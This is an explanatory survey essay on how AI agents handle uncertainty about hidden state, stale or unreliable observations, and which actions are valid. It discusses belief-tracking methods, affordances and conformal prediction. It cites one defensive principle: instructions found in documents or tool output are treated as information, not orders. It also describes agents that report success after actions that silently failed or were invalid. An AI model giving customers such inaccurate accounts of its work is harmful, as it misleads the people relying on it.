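An agent may not have observed some of the facts relevant to its task. A household robot that has to slice a loaf of bread may not have opened the drawer that may hold the knives, and a software agent that has to restore a company's website after a crash may not have read the server's configuration file. An agent can look for missing facts, but it can't look everywhere. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of a company's digital workspace, where the state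 may include millions of files, service settings and system logs. That is too much to fit into a language model's prompt, and the agent won't have permission to read all of it.

Other facts were true when the agent observed them but have changed since. The robot saw the bread knife on the counter an hour ago, and someone may have put it in the dishwasher. The software agent tested the code before a colleague edited it. Agents that work through a computer screen can have this problem within seconds. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid when the agent performs it, for example because a pop-up has appeared. These agents usually take a screenshot, reason, click, wait a fixed time and take another screenshot, so they miss whatever happens while they are reasoning.

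Facts about the user can also go out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which new information undermines something an agent has stored about a user. Models often accepted questions that assumed the old fact was still true. They also had trouble recognising that one change can affect other memories. For example, a user who mentions moving to another city has probably changed gyms too.

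Observations can also be wrong or ambiguous. The robot's camera may mistake a carving knife for a bread knife. The software agent may get a time-out from an outside service, which could mean that the service is down or that it is limiting requests for a few minutes. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports a test of 14 models in which web search, a program that runs code and a second language model acting as an assistant all returned plausible but false results. On average, the models adopted the false result more than a third of the time with each tool, and 68% of the time with web search. They often dropped an answer they had got right without a tool. According to *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that benefit from accurate tools can do worse with persistently misleading ones than with no evidence.

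Some outcomes are random. A robot's grip slips now and then, and restarting a server works only on some attempts. An agent can't determine the outcome of such an action by looking beforehand, so it has to check the result afterwards and plan for failure. What counts as random depends partly on what the agent could find out. If the grip slips only when the handle is greasy, then a robot that can detect grease is uncertain about an unobserved fact rather than a random outcome.

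The POMDP represents the agent's ignorance of things it has never seen in the starting belief, random outcomes and unseen changes in the transition probabilities, and unreliable readings in the observation probabilities. The distinction matters in practice because a second look will reveal that someone has moved the knife, but if the camera misidentifies one knife as another, a second reading will probably contain the same error.

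### What was uncertain in 19,022 steps

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, counted the uncertainties in recorded shop and airline runs from τ-bench. They wanted to justify a method that decides whether an agent should ask the user or look something up. They found 19,022 steps (single messages or tool calls) that involved some uncertainty. The missing information concerned the world in 89.1% of these steps and the user in 10.9%.

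| What was uncertain | Steps | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which customer, order or booking | 6,438 | 33.8% | The agent lacks a user ID and a reservation ID |
| The current state of a record | 3,880 | 20.4% | The agent has to retrieve a reservation before acting |
| The values in a tool call | 2,356 | 12.4% | A search for a return flight swaps origin and destination |
| The user's intent or preference | 2,075 | 10.9% | The customer has to choose a return flight |
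| A calculation | 1,751 | 9.2% | The agent arrives at $255, but the tool's output gives $305 |
| Whether the plan is complete | 1,243 | 6.5% | The agent books a replacement without checking that it cancelled the original |
| Nothing the user needed to answer | 645 | 3.4% | The agent asks for an order detail that it could look up |
| The company's rules | 596 | 3.1% | The agent doesn't know whether it may remove a passenger |
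| Whether part of the request remains | 38 | 0.2% | The agent declares success too early |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted the labels. For each step, it received the task, the recent conversation, the reference solution and whatever the tools returned next. It marked whether anything was uncertain, attributed the uncertainty to the user or the world, and wrote a free-form description of the case. Li and colleagues corrected the labels by hand, then grouped the descriptions into the nine categories, with one category per step.

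One paper classifies a case as uncertainty about the world if the agent could settle it from customer profiles, tools, the written policy, a calculation or the conversation so far. "The world" therefore covers everything except the customer's wishes, which is much broader than hidden state. An agent that adds up fares and gets $255 instead of $305 may have all the facts it needs, and its arithmetic error is a matter of output uncertainty. When an agent asks the customer for an order detail it could have looked up, the case is counted in this category because the agent chose the wrong source, not because a separate fact was hidden. Swapping the origin and destination is also usually a slip. Doubts about removing a passenger concern which actions are valid.

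Only the first two categories in the table are mostly about hidden state. Together they have 10,318 steps, or 54% of the total. Some of these steps are debatable, since an agent can't open a customer's profile until the customer has said who they are. But they outnumber the steps about the user's wishes by five to one, so the general direction of the result holds.

The ratio also depends on the test. τ-bench removes ambiguity from its customers' instructions, so an agent that dealt with vaguer customers would presumably face more uncertainty about the user. Step counts also don't measure how much a wrong guess matters. An agent may need several lookups to find a booking and only one question to learn that the customer wants to cancel it, but a wrong guess about the cancellation makes the whole run fail.

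The labels describe the agent's uncertainty from an outside view, since GPT-5.5 had access to the reference solution and the later results. The agent that swapped the two airports may have had no doubts. The examples that Li and colleagues give also come from runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer agents would probably make fewer of the arithmetic errors and slips.

### The transcript as memory

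After an agent looks up a reservation, it has to remember what it found and use it. Most agents record this only in the growing transcript of the run, so the language model has to work out the current situation from the transcript every time it chooses an action.

The transcript contains everything the agent has observed, so in principle the model could infer the best possible belief from it. But the transcript gets longer with every step, and the important facts make up less and less of it. A language model may also choose different actions when the same evidence appears in a different order or wording, even though the evidence leads to the same belief under Bayes' rule (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026, *Belief-State Engine*).

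A model can also overlook something it has just read. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated household that finds a knife on a table, then reasons that it still needs to find one and goes off to search. They call this observational neglect, and found it in most of the failed runs they examined in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

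To find out what the agents believed at such moments, Wang and colleagues added a yes-or-no question to the transcript, such as whether the key is in the box. They then compared the model's raw scores, or logits, for "yes" and "no" as the next word. Because some questions invite a "yes" regardless of the facts, they subtracted the difference that the same question produced with an empty transcript:

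A = y × {[ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)]}

Here ℓ is the logit, h the transcript, q the question and ∅ the empty transcript. The factor y is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no, so A is positive when the model favours the true answer. As a check, the answers were compared with the agents' next piece of reasoning. The two agreed in 96% of cases where the reasoning implied "no" and 92% where it implied "yes".

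Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases of neglect and asked the question at three points. Before the agent acted, A was close to zero, meaning the agent had no strong opinion. After the agent acted but before it saw the result, A became strongly negative because the agent had formed a wrong expectation. Seeing the result raised A slightly, but it stayed negative. They call this belief inertia, meaning that the agent keeps a belief that its own observations contradict.

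Agents might show belief inertia because they overlook the crucial observation in a long transcript. One experiment tested this by cutting the transcript to the last two turns, so that the observation was one of the few things left. Belief inertia persisted in 95% of the cases. Another experiment added a description of the true state to the transcript. A became positive and the agents succeeded much more often, so they could do the tasks once they knew the true state.

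This second experiment is weaker evidence about the cause than it looks, because a description of the true state may contain more than the observation the agent missed, and it spells out the situation just before the agent decides. The agents may have needed a plainer statement of the facts rather than a correction of a persistent inner belief. The 100 cases were chosen because neglect had occurred, so they don't measure how often it occurs. The training experiments used models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

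Larger models can also leave observations unused in software tasks. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) planted ready-made solutions in tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line. Agents found the solutions in about 80% of runs but used them in only 37–50%. This isn't necessarily belief inertia, because an agent may avoid a ready-made solution if using it looks like cheating.

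Belief inertia seems to be the opposite of the problem with unreliable tools. The household agents kept a false belief when a correct observation contradicted it, while the agents with corrupted tools gave up correct answers for false ones. Telling agents to trust their observations more would help in the first case and hurt in the second. Both groups lacked a way to weigh an observation by its reliability, which Bayes' rule does through observation probabilities.

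Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, that deals mainly with inertia. At each step the agent writes down what it expected to observe, compares this with what it observed, and writes a new summary of the state, which replaces most of the transcript. Success rates rose by about 10 points on average across three household and science benchmarks for small models trained to do this. They rose by about 3 points for DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that was only given instructions. The method makes agents give more weight to observations, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that noisy observations may make the agents' beliefs unstable.

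### Beliefs that prevent their own correction

A wrong belief does more damage if it stops the agent from collecting evidence against it. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gets several time-outs from an outside service and stores the conclusion that the service has failed. In later sessions it reads this note and avoids the service, so it never finds out whether the service was only limiting requests for a few minutes.

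Their solution is to store competing explanations, each with its own probability. When a new observation supports an explanation with strength Δ, its probability p becomes

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

up to a maximum of 0.99. An explanation with a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.7 after evidence of strength 0.4. The agent sees all the explanations when it consults its memory, so it still has a reason to try the service again.

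Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are not a proper belief, because the probabilities of competing explanations don't have to add up to one. The formula also treats every observation as independent evidence. Five time-outs during one busy minute provide little more evidence than one does, but the formula could make a permanent failure look nearly certain after them.

In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and Nare, 2026), agents did better at tasks with hidden facts when they could query an explicit belief about what was known and uncertain. This gain was additional to the gain from simulating the effects of actions in advance. The paper left how to learn an accurate belief to later work. Agent-BRACE has a language model write the belief, while the Belief-State Engine calculates it with Bayes' rule.

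### Agent-BRACE: a second model that writes the belief

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan et al., 2026) splits the agent into two language models that start as copies of the same small model. One, the belief model, receives the goal, the previous belief and the latest observation. It writes a list of short claims, each with one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. In a text adventure, it might write that the agent is confirmed to be in the kitchen, that the east exit almost certainly leads to the hallway, and that the cookbook's location is unknown. The list must cover the agent's location, possessions and progress, as well as the exits and relevant objects, and may not include plans.

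The policy model then chooses an action. Its prompt contains the goal, the new belief and the latest observation, but not the transcript, so the prompt stays about the same length however long the game lasts.

Singh and colleagues first trained the belief model on examples by GPT-5.4 mini, mainly to teach it the format. They then trained both models together by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and gets a reward for good results. The policy model's reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The belief model's reward is

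R = format × ¼ (tracking + correctness + diversity + success).

The format term wipes out the reward if the list breaks the rules. Tracking measures whether the belief model added new facts and removed the ones they contradict. With N for the number of items of each kind, it is

N_new ÷ (N_new + N_missing) × (1 − N_stale ÷ N_total).

If the model records three of the four new facts in an observation and one of its ten claims is out of date, tracking is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. For correctness, a larger language model compares every claim with the true state of the game. A correct claim gets full credit if its label is suitable and half credit if it isn't. Diversity is the entropy of the labels and is highest when the model uses all seven equally often. The success term is larger for beliefs early in a successful run.

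The models trained only on Quest, a text game in which the agent explores rooms and handles keys, doors and containers. They were then tested on harder Quest games and two other kinds of game, a treasure hunt in a maze and a cooking task. The success rates below are percentages for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. "Direct action" is the same model trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions from the transcript. *PABU* (2026) describes a method that also replaces the full transcript, using a record of the agent's progress and selected earlier steps.

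| Method | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.5 | 65.0 | 69.5 | 65.3 |
| Direct action | 74.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| *PABU* | 82.2 | 73.5 | 32.5 | 62.7 |
| Agent-BRACE | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 |

Agent-BRACE did clearly better than direct action at Quest and the treasure hunt but worse at cooking, where it did no better than the untrained model. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, it had the best result in all three games and averaged 72.8%, compared with 58.3% for direct action. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B reached only 30.7% with Agent-BRACE and 27.9% with direct action.

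Singh and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When they reduced the seven labels to "confirmed" and "unknown", the average for Qwen3-4B fell from 79.3% to 65.3%. It fell to 56.7% when they left the belief model untrained, and to 45.3% when an untrained model wrote an ordinary summary instead of labelled claims. So the labels helped even without training, but training the belief model helped more. Removing the tracking and correctness rewards, however, raised success at cooking from 69% to 82%, while lowering it in the other two games. Beliefs that the larger model judged more accurate apparently don't always lead to better actions.

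The main drawback of this approach is that the labels are coarse and have no fixed meaning. To measure calibration, Singh and colleagues assigned each label a probability, such as 1 for "confirmed", 0.75 for "probable" and 0.5 for "possible". They then calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the assigned probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Lower is better, and rating every claim 50% likely scores 0.25. The belief model's score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to about 0.28 by step 14. Both scores are above the 0.25 of random guessing, although the paper describes the result as well below it.

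Part of the problem is that the scoring treats "unknown" as 0, as if the model had called the claim false, although the model was told to use that label for claims without evidence. Of the claims labelled "unknown", 68% were true in the first few steps and 54% in later ones, so a value of 50% would have been nearly right for the later steps. The strongest labels were reliable, as at least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" ones were true. But the share of claims labelled "confirmed" grew from 21% to 52% during a game, so the score may have improved partly because the agent had seen more for itself.

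The diversity reward is a questionable way to encourage honest uncertainty. It rewards the model for using "doubtful" as often as "confirmed", even when the agent has seen everything that matters. Because each claim has a separate label, a model can also label both "the key is in the kitchen" and "the key is in the bedroom" as "probable".

Training requires access to the true state, which a game can provide but an office or a real kitchen can't. The instructions also require the belief model to label whatever it has observed in the current turn as confirmed. That works in these text games because their descriptions are accurate. In the test with corrupted web searches, the model would have labeled a false result as confirmed.

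### The Belief-State Engine: calculating the belief outside the model

Chattopadhayay and Halder use a small conventional program, rather than the language model, to track the state. The program stores a probability for every possible state and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each step. It first predicts how the agent's last action may have changed the state, then corrects the prediction using the latest observation. The language model receives these probabilities and a fixed description of the actions and rewards, and chooses an action without seeing the transcript.

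In the tiger problem, a standard puzzle in the study of POMDPs, a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent doesn't know which. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door without the tiger and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, losing 1 point each time, and when it does, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

Suppose the agent has heard the tiger once, on the left. If both doors were equally likely before, the probability that the tiger is on the left is now 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so it is better to pay one point and listen again. If the second sound also comes from the left, the probability rises to

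0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97,

and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7 points on average. If the second sound comes from the right, the two cancel out and the agent is back at 0.5. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing here. Opening a door does, because the puzzle then places the tiger at random again, and the prediction step resets the belief to 0.5. An earlier version of the engine left this step out and would have kept the old belief.

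Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the engine with GPT-4o in 40 rounds of the puzzle. With the calculated belief, the model listened again 1.45 times on average after the first sound and chose the right door in 38 rounds. It chose correctly in 32 rounds both when it saw only the latest observation and when it kept its own description of the belief in ordinary language. In both of those conditions it always opened a door straight after the first sound.

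The result is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The average score was 3.1 with the engine and −12.0 without it, and the 95% confidence intervals (−4.4 to 8.2 and −25.8 to 1.8) overlap. In a separate run with the same settings, the engine succeeded only 21 times out of 25. The abstract mentions six rival methods, ten variations of the engine and a replication with an open model. Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two rivals and three variations, and no replication, because of the cost of the model calls.

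The second test was a simulated attack on six computers, each either vulnerable or secure, giving 64 possible states. Scans gave some false results. The engine scored −2.8 on average, compared with −5.4 for the model that saw only the latest observation and 7.9 for the one that described its belief in words. The intervals overlapped so much that this ranking means little. The simulation left out how actions affect the computers' security, so it tested how the engine handles unreliable observations but not random changes.

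The engine's advantage is that its belief is exactly right if its model of the environment is right. But someone has to supply that model, including every state, the effects of every action and the error rates of every observation. Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest that this is realistic for, say, a security team with a documented inventory of its systems. It is much harder for an airline's customer service, where the error rates of customers' replies are unknown.

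The number of possible states also grows very quickly. A kitchen with 20 objects that could each be in one of 10 places has 10²⁰ possible arrangements, far too many to store. Approximate methods can help, for example by tracking a sample of the possible states, but they still need transition and observation probabilities. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that these could be learned from data, in which case the belief's accuracy is limited by what the system has learned.

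If an observation is impossible under every state on the list, the engine can't calculate a new belief because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. It records the event for a person to review and continues with an arbitrary substitute belief. This failure at least shows that the model of the environment is wrong. An error that leaves every observation possible is more dangerous. If a scan is wrong 30% of the time but the model sets its error rate at 10%, the engine will keep producing precise but overconfident probabilities, and the language model can't notice the contradictions because it has no transcript.

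## How can it be uncertain which actions are valid?

The Belief-State Engine gives its language model a fixed list of actions along with the probabilities. An agent working in an airline's database or on someone's phone often has no complete list. It may know which ticket the customer holds and that the customer wants to fly on Saturday instead, but not whether it can make the change or whether the airline allows it.

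### Four questions about an action

An action is valid if the agent can execute it, it has its intended effect in the current state, it is permitted, and the user wants that effect. An action that can't be executed also can't have its intended effect, but an action can fail any one of the other three conditions and meet the rest. In the second row of this table, the airline's cancel command is assumed to apply to a whole reservation.

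| Action | Executes? | Intended effect? | Permitted? | What the customer wants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a business ticket to a Saturday flight that is full | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel a business reservation to give up one seat, when the customer's brother is on it too | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Move a basic economy ticket to Saturday | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cancel a business ticket when the customer wanted a later flight | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

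Only the full flight produces an error message. In the other three cases the software reports success, so an agent that takes the absence of errors as a sign of validity will tell the customer that everything is settled. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian et al., 2026) gives a similar example from online shopping. A user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing. The command to place the order succeeds and buys everything in the cart.

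The agent also has to get the answers from different sources. The booking system can show whether there is a seat on Saturday, and the documentation or the reservation may show what cancelling does. Only the customer knows whether they would rather fly later or have a refund. Permission has to come from the airline, so a customer can't grant it by saying "I'm sure it's fine".

### Affordances

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" in 1977 for what an environment allows a particular creature to do. Water affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, turned this into a definition for agents that learn by trial and error. They give each action a an intent, I_a(s), which is the distribution over next states that the action should produce from state s. State s affords the action if the real distribution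 is close enough to the intended one:

d(I_a(s), P(· | s, a)) ≤ ε

P(· | s, a) is the true distribution over next states, and ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions.

Suppose the agent intends to move the customer to the Saturday flight, but in 10% of such cases someone else takes the last seat first. Under the intent, "has a seat on Saturday" has a probability of 1. The true probabilities are 0.9 for that outcome and 0.1 for "nothing has changed". The distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so the state affords the action at a tolerance of 0.1 but not at 0.05.

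The definition deliberately ignores whether the result is desirable. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine, which affords making coffee even to someone about to go to bed. The reward function has to represent that this person shouldn't drink it.

Affordances make planning cheaper, because the agent can skip every action that the state doesn't afford and assume that the others do what they should. Khetarpal and colleagues prove a limit on what the second shortcut costs. If the intended and true distributions never differ by more than ε (this time without halving the sum), the agent loses at most

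2εγR_max ÷ (1 − γ)²

in total reward. R_max is the largest reward for a single step, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the total can't exceed 10. An ε of 0.01 then costs at most 1.8, but an ε of 0.05 could cost as much as 9, so the guarantee is only informative for actions that almost always work.

In this framework, an agent can be uncertain whether an action will have its intended effect. Someone still has to supply the list of actions and an intent for each, unless the agent learns the intents.

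Language models can guess affordances from a description of the scene. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) use them this way for a robot arm that handles blocks on a table. They separate what the robot can do regardless of the task, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it, from actions that make sense only for certain tasks. Stacking a red block on a blue one, for example, is useful for building a tower but may be wrong if the job is to put all the blocks in a box. In one experiment, the planner had a perfect simulator and could predict the result of any action it considered. Errors in the list of afforded actions still caused it to fail badly when it had little time to search, because accurate predictions don't help with an action the planner has already ruled out.

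### Actions that are only sometimes available

An advertising system may be unable to show the advert it selects because the campaign has run out of money. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) models such cases by giving the agent a random subset of the actions each time it reaches a state.

They show why this matters with an example that has two states. In the first, the agent can stay or go to the second, and earns 0.5 either way. In the second, it can always return for no reward, but with probability p it can also return by an action called Up, which pays 1. An agent that plans as if Up were always available will keep going to the second state. It earns 0.5 on the way there and an average of p on the way back, so if p = 0.2 it averages 0.35 per step, less than the 0.5 it would earn by staying in the first state. An agent rebooking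 a passenger through a busy airport faces the same kind of calculation if the connecting flight is often full.

Boutilier and colleagues prove that an agent can represent its best policy with one ranked list of actions for each state, taking the highest-ranked action available. This works because the value of an available action doesn't depend on which other actions are available. The agent therefore doesn't need a separate state for each possible set of available actions, which with ten actions would turn every state into as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

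The agent in this model sees exactly which actions are available when it arrives in a state, but it is uncertain which will be available later. The model also assumes that availability depends only on the current state, not on what happened before. That may be reasonable for adverts, but a flight that was full a minute ago is probably still full. Boutilier and colleagues mention related research on route planning in which a road that was blocked once stays blocked, which is closer to the airline's situation.

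### Actions the agent doesn't know about

An agent may also be unaware that an action exists. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) models this with a Markov decision process, which is a POMDP without the hidden state. The agent knows only some of the available actions, but it has a special "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged and may reveal another action.

The key quantity is D(j, t), the probability that the t-th attempt to explore reveals a new action if j actions remain hidden and all earlier attempts failed. It can rise with t, as when someone looking for the power button on a new phone rules out places. It can also fall, as when a mathematician who has looked for a proof for years starts to doubt that there is one.

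Halpern and colleagues prove that everything depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) and so on. If each term is below 1 and the sum is finite, no method can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour, however long the agent explores. With D(1, t) = 1 ÷ (t + 1)², for example, the probability of having found nothing after t attempts is

(t + 2) ÷ (2(t + 1)).

This is 75% after one attempt, 55% after ten and 50.5% after a hundred, and it never falls below one half. If the sum is infinite, the agent can learn to act nearly optimally. It can do so in a reasonable time if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts.

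Their algorithm stops exploring a state once the D(1, t) add up to at least ln(4N ÷ δ), where N is the number of possible states and δ is the permitted failure probability. For one state, a δ of 5% and a constant 10% chance of discovery per attempt, this takes 44 attempts. If there was something to find, the chance of having missed it is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%.

The model requires the agent to know D. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) applies it to robots, which can make an enormous number of movements, few of them useful. A robot's designer can estimate how often a random search finds a useful movement, but nobody has comparable figures for how likely an airline's agent is to discover a new command by reading another page of documentation.

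Halpern and colleagues also assume that the agent suspects there are more actions to find. They exclude agents that don't suspect this, because such agents would never explore. This simplification is fair for their theorem, but it leaves out what seems to be a common failure in language-model agents.

An agent can also write its own new actions. In *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) had a language model write actions as short Python programs that combine basic commands. An agent that makes cocktails could get a single action that gathers and mixes the ingredients. The agent tries its actions on practice tasks, and the model rewrites a faulty program or adds a note on how to use it. The method generates several revisions each time and keeps the one with the highest score, which is the share of practice tasks solved plus the share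 of steps that executed. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, it beat an agent that wrote down lessons from its failures by 32%. Zhao and colleagues point out that an executable action may still have unmet conditions or no effect. The score also doesn't account for whether an action is permitted, which is harmless in a simulated kitchen but would be a serious omission for an agent that writes its own commands for a company's database.

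### Stopping at familiar tools

Jiang and colleagues found that language-model agents often behave as if the tools they have already seen were the only ones. They tested agents in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps filled with an imaginary user's emails, orders and contacts. One agent had to delete a payment card from every app that stored it, but stopped after deleting the card from one app. It never looked at the other apps' commands, so it didn't find out that they could store cards too.

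Agents also made assumptions about the contents of things they hadn't read. After finding a note or record, an agent might write a program to extract data from it without first opening it to check its layout.

Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini from AppWorld and 30 from ALFWorld to see how common such failures were. They checked whether the agent had the information it needed when it made a faulty write, meaning an action that changes something.

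| Cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never obtained the information | 11 | 8 |
| The agent had the information but overlooked it | 10 | 20 |
| Something else | 9 | 2 |

These samples are small. The 11 cases in AppWorld are 37% of the runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the AppWorld runs and a text-matching program labelled the ALFWorld runs, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. The categories also don't correspond exactly to uncertainty about actions. An agent that replied to an email it should have forwarded chose an invalid action, but it counts under "something else". The large number of overlooked facts in ALFWorld is consistent with the observational neglect that Wang and colleagues found there.

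The proposed remedy, ACCORD, adds a second agent that checks each write the main agent proposes before it is carried out. The second agent can point out facts from earlier in the run and look things up, but it can't change anything. It then approves the write or sends it back with the evidence against it. After a fixed number of rejections, the next proposal goes through regardless, presumably to prevent an endless loop. The main agent is also told to survey the environment before starting and to inspect contents instead of guessing.

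On the harder half of AppWorld, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 42% to 63% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73% to 84%. A test with parts of the method removed shows where GPT-5-mini's gains came from:

| Setup | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.7 | 42.0 |
| Told to survey the environment first | 61.9 | not reported |
| Told to inspect contents | 69.6 | 54.2 |
| Both instructions | 72.0 | 60.4 |
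| Both instructions and the checking agent | 78.0 | 62.6 |

On the harder tasks, the two instructions alone provide 18.4 of the 20.6 points gained. The checking agent, which Jiang and colleagues present as the core of the method, adds only 2.2 points and requires extra model calls before every write. On the normal tasks, it adds 6 points. Surveying everything at the start didn't help by itself. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because the agent doesn't yet know what it will need, and the useful facts are hard to pick out by the time it acts.

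Asking a model to reconsider its proposed action without looking anything up lowered its success rate from 64% to 60% on the normal tasks. The model often rejected good actions because of wrong assumptions about the apps. This fits the idea that the agents failed because they lacked facts, rather than because they reflected too little.

In AppWorld, the agent can look through all the commands. Finding tools is harder in τ-Knowledge's simulated bank, because most of them appear only in the bank's documents. Agents still failed most tasks when they were given exactly the right documents, so learning that an action exists doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it correctly.

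### Unclear permission

None of these formal models represents permission separately, and a penalty for forbidden actions helps only if the rulebook covers the case.

An agent may be unsure whether an action is allowed because it doesn't know all the facts. The airline's rules clearly allow an insured economy passenger to cancel because of illness, so an agent that is unsure whether a passenger qualifies only has to find out about the insurance and the illness. But an agent can also know every fact and still be unsure. For example, the rules don't settle whether a customer who has upgraded a basic economy ticket to economy can change flights, and the reservation doesn't contain the answer. The agent can't find out by trying the change either, because the software accepts forbidden changes.

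Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives general guidance for such gaps. It calls a business that builds a product on Claude an operator, and the airline is the operator in this example. When the operator's instructions don't cover a case, Claude should act within their spirit. If two operator instructions conflict and one is more cautious, Claude should err towards that one. Claude should treat instructions that appear in a document or a tool's output as information, not orders. It should also take special care before destructive actions, when pausing for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

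This guidance narrows the agent's options for the upgraded ticket but doesn't settle whether to allow the change. If the airline bars changes because basic economy is cheap, a customer who has since paid the economy price should be able to change flights. If the airline wants to stop people from buying the cheapest ticket and upgrading only once their plans fall through, allowing the change would defeat the purpose of the rule. Both readings fit the spirit of the instructions. The agent may also be unable to undo the change once someone else has bought the old seat, so it would be sensible to ask an airline employee, but some agents can only talk to the customer.

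### KnowNo: a set of candidate actions

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way for a robot to recognise when it can't choose between actions. The method, KnowNo, narrows the candidates down to a set that probably contains the right one. If the set contains only one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

In a method by Ren and colleagues, a language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, then suggests four different next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and has the model choose a letter from A to E. The probability of each letter serves as the confidence score for that option. The method compares letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length.

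These scores can be badly wrong, so the method corrects for errors with a statistical technique called conformal prediction. People label the right option in N example scenarios. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so high scores mark cases where the model did badly. If the user will accept a failure rate of ε, the cutoff q̂ is the score at position

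⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

when the scores run from lowest to highest (the brackets mean rounding up). In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

Suppose there are 99 examples and the user accepts 15% failures. The cutoff is then the 85th score. If that score is 0.9, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.1. Now suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.7, the metal bowl 0.2 and every other option less than 0.1, two options remain and the robot asks which bowl to use.

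The resulting guarantee is

P(the set contains the right action) ≥ 1 − ε.

If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it lands in the first 85 at least 85% of the time. Whenever it does, the set contains the right option. This holds even if the model is poor. GPT-3.5 had a strong bias towards the letters D and E, and with KnowNo it still planned correctly in 87% of cases, but it asked for help in 86%.

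An 85% success rate per step would be too low for tasks with several steps, because five independent steps would all succeed only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). Ren and colleagues instead score each example task by its worst step, the one where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. A cutoff based on these scores covers every step of a new task at once with probability 1 − ε.

### What the guarantee assumes

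The 85% is an average over scenarios and doesn't apply to any particular one. A robot could meet the target by handling every clear request correctly and failing on most ambiguous ones, as long as those were rare. The 85% is also an average over possible sets of examples. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter cutoff so that the target rate would hold for their particular set with 99% confidence.

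The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. If a robot is calibrated in one kitchen, the guarantee does not apply in another, or in the same kitchen after the owner buys new appliances. The guarantee also requires that the person answers correctly when asked, that the text describes all the relevant objects, and that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses.

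The experiments show how much the last condition matters. With a target of 85%, a mobile robot in an office kitchen chose correctly in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. Of the four questions, KnowNo mainly addresses which action the user wants and, in some cases such as the metal bowl, whether an action is safe. It assumes that the action will execute and have its effect.

The robots also asked for help often. In that kitchen, the robot asked in 67% of trials. In a task where a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to someone's tastes, it asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. With help, 76% of its plans were correct, which met its target of 75%. When it couldn't ask, 41% were correct. The language model was PaLM 2, which is long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would have to ask.

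### Robots that may not be able to do it

Later methods still calibrate over a whole task. *CoFineLLM* (2025) also scores each example mission by its worst step, and combines this with further training of the language model that plans.

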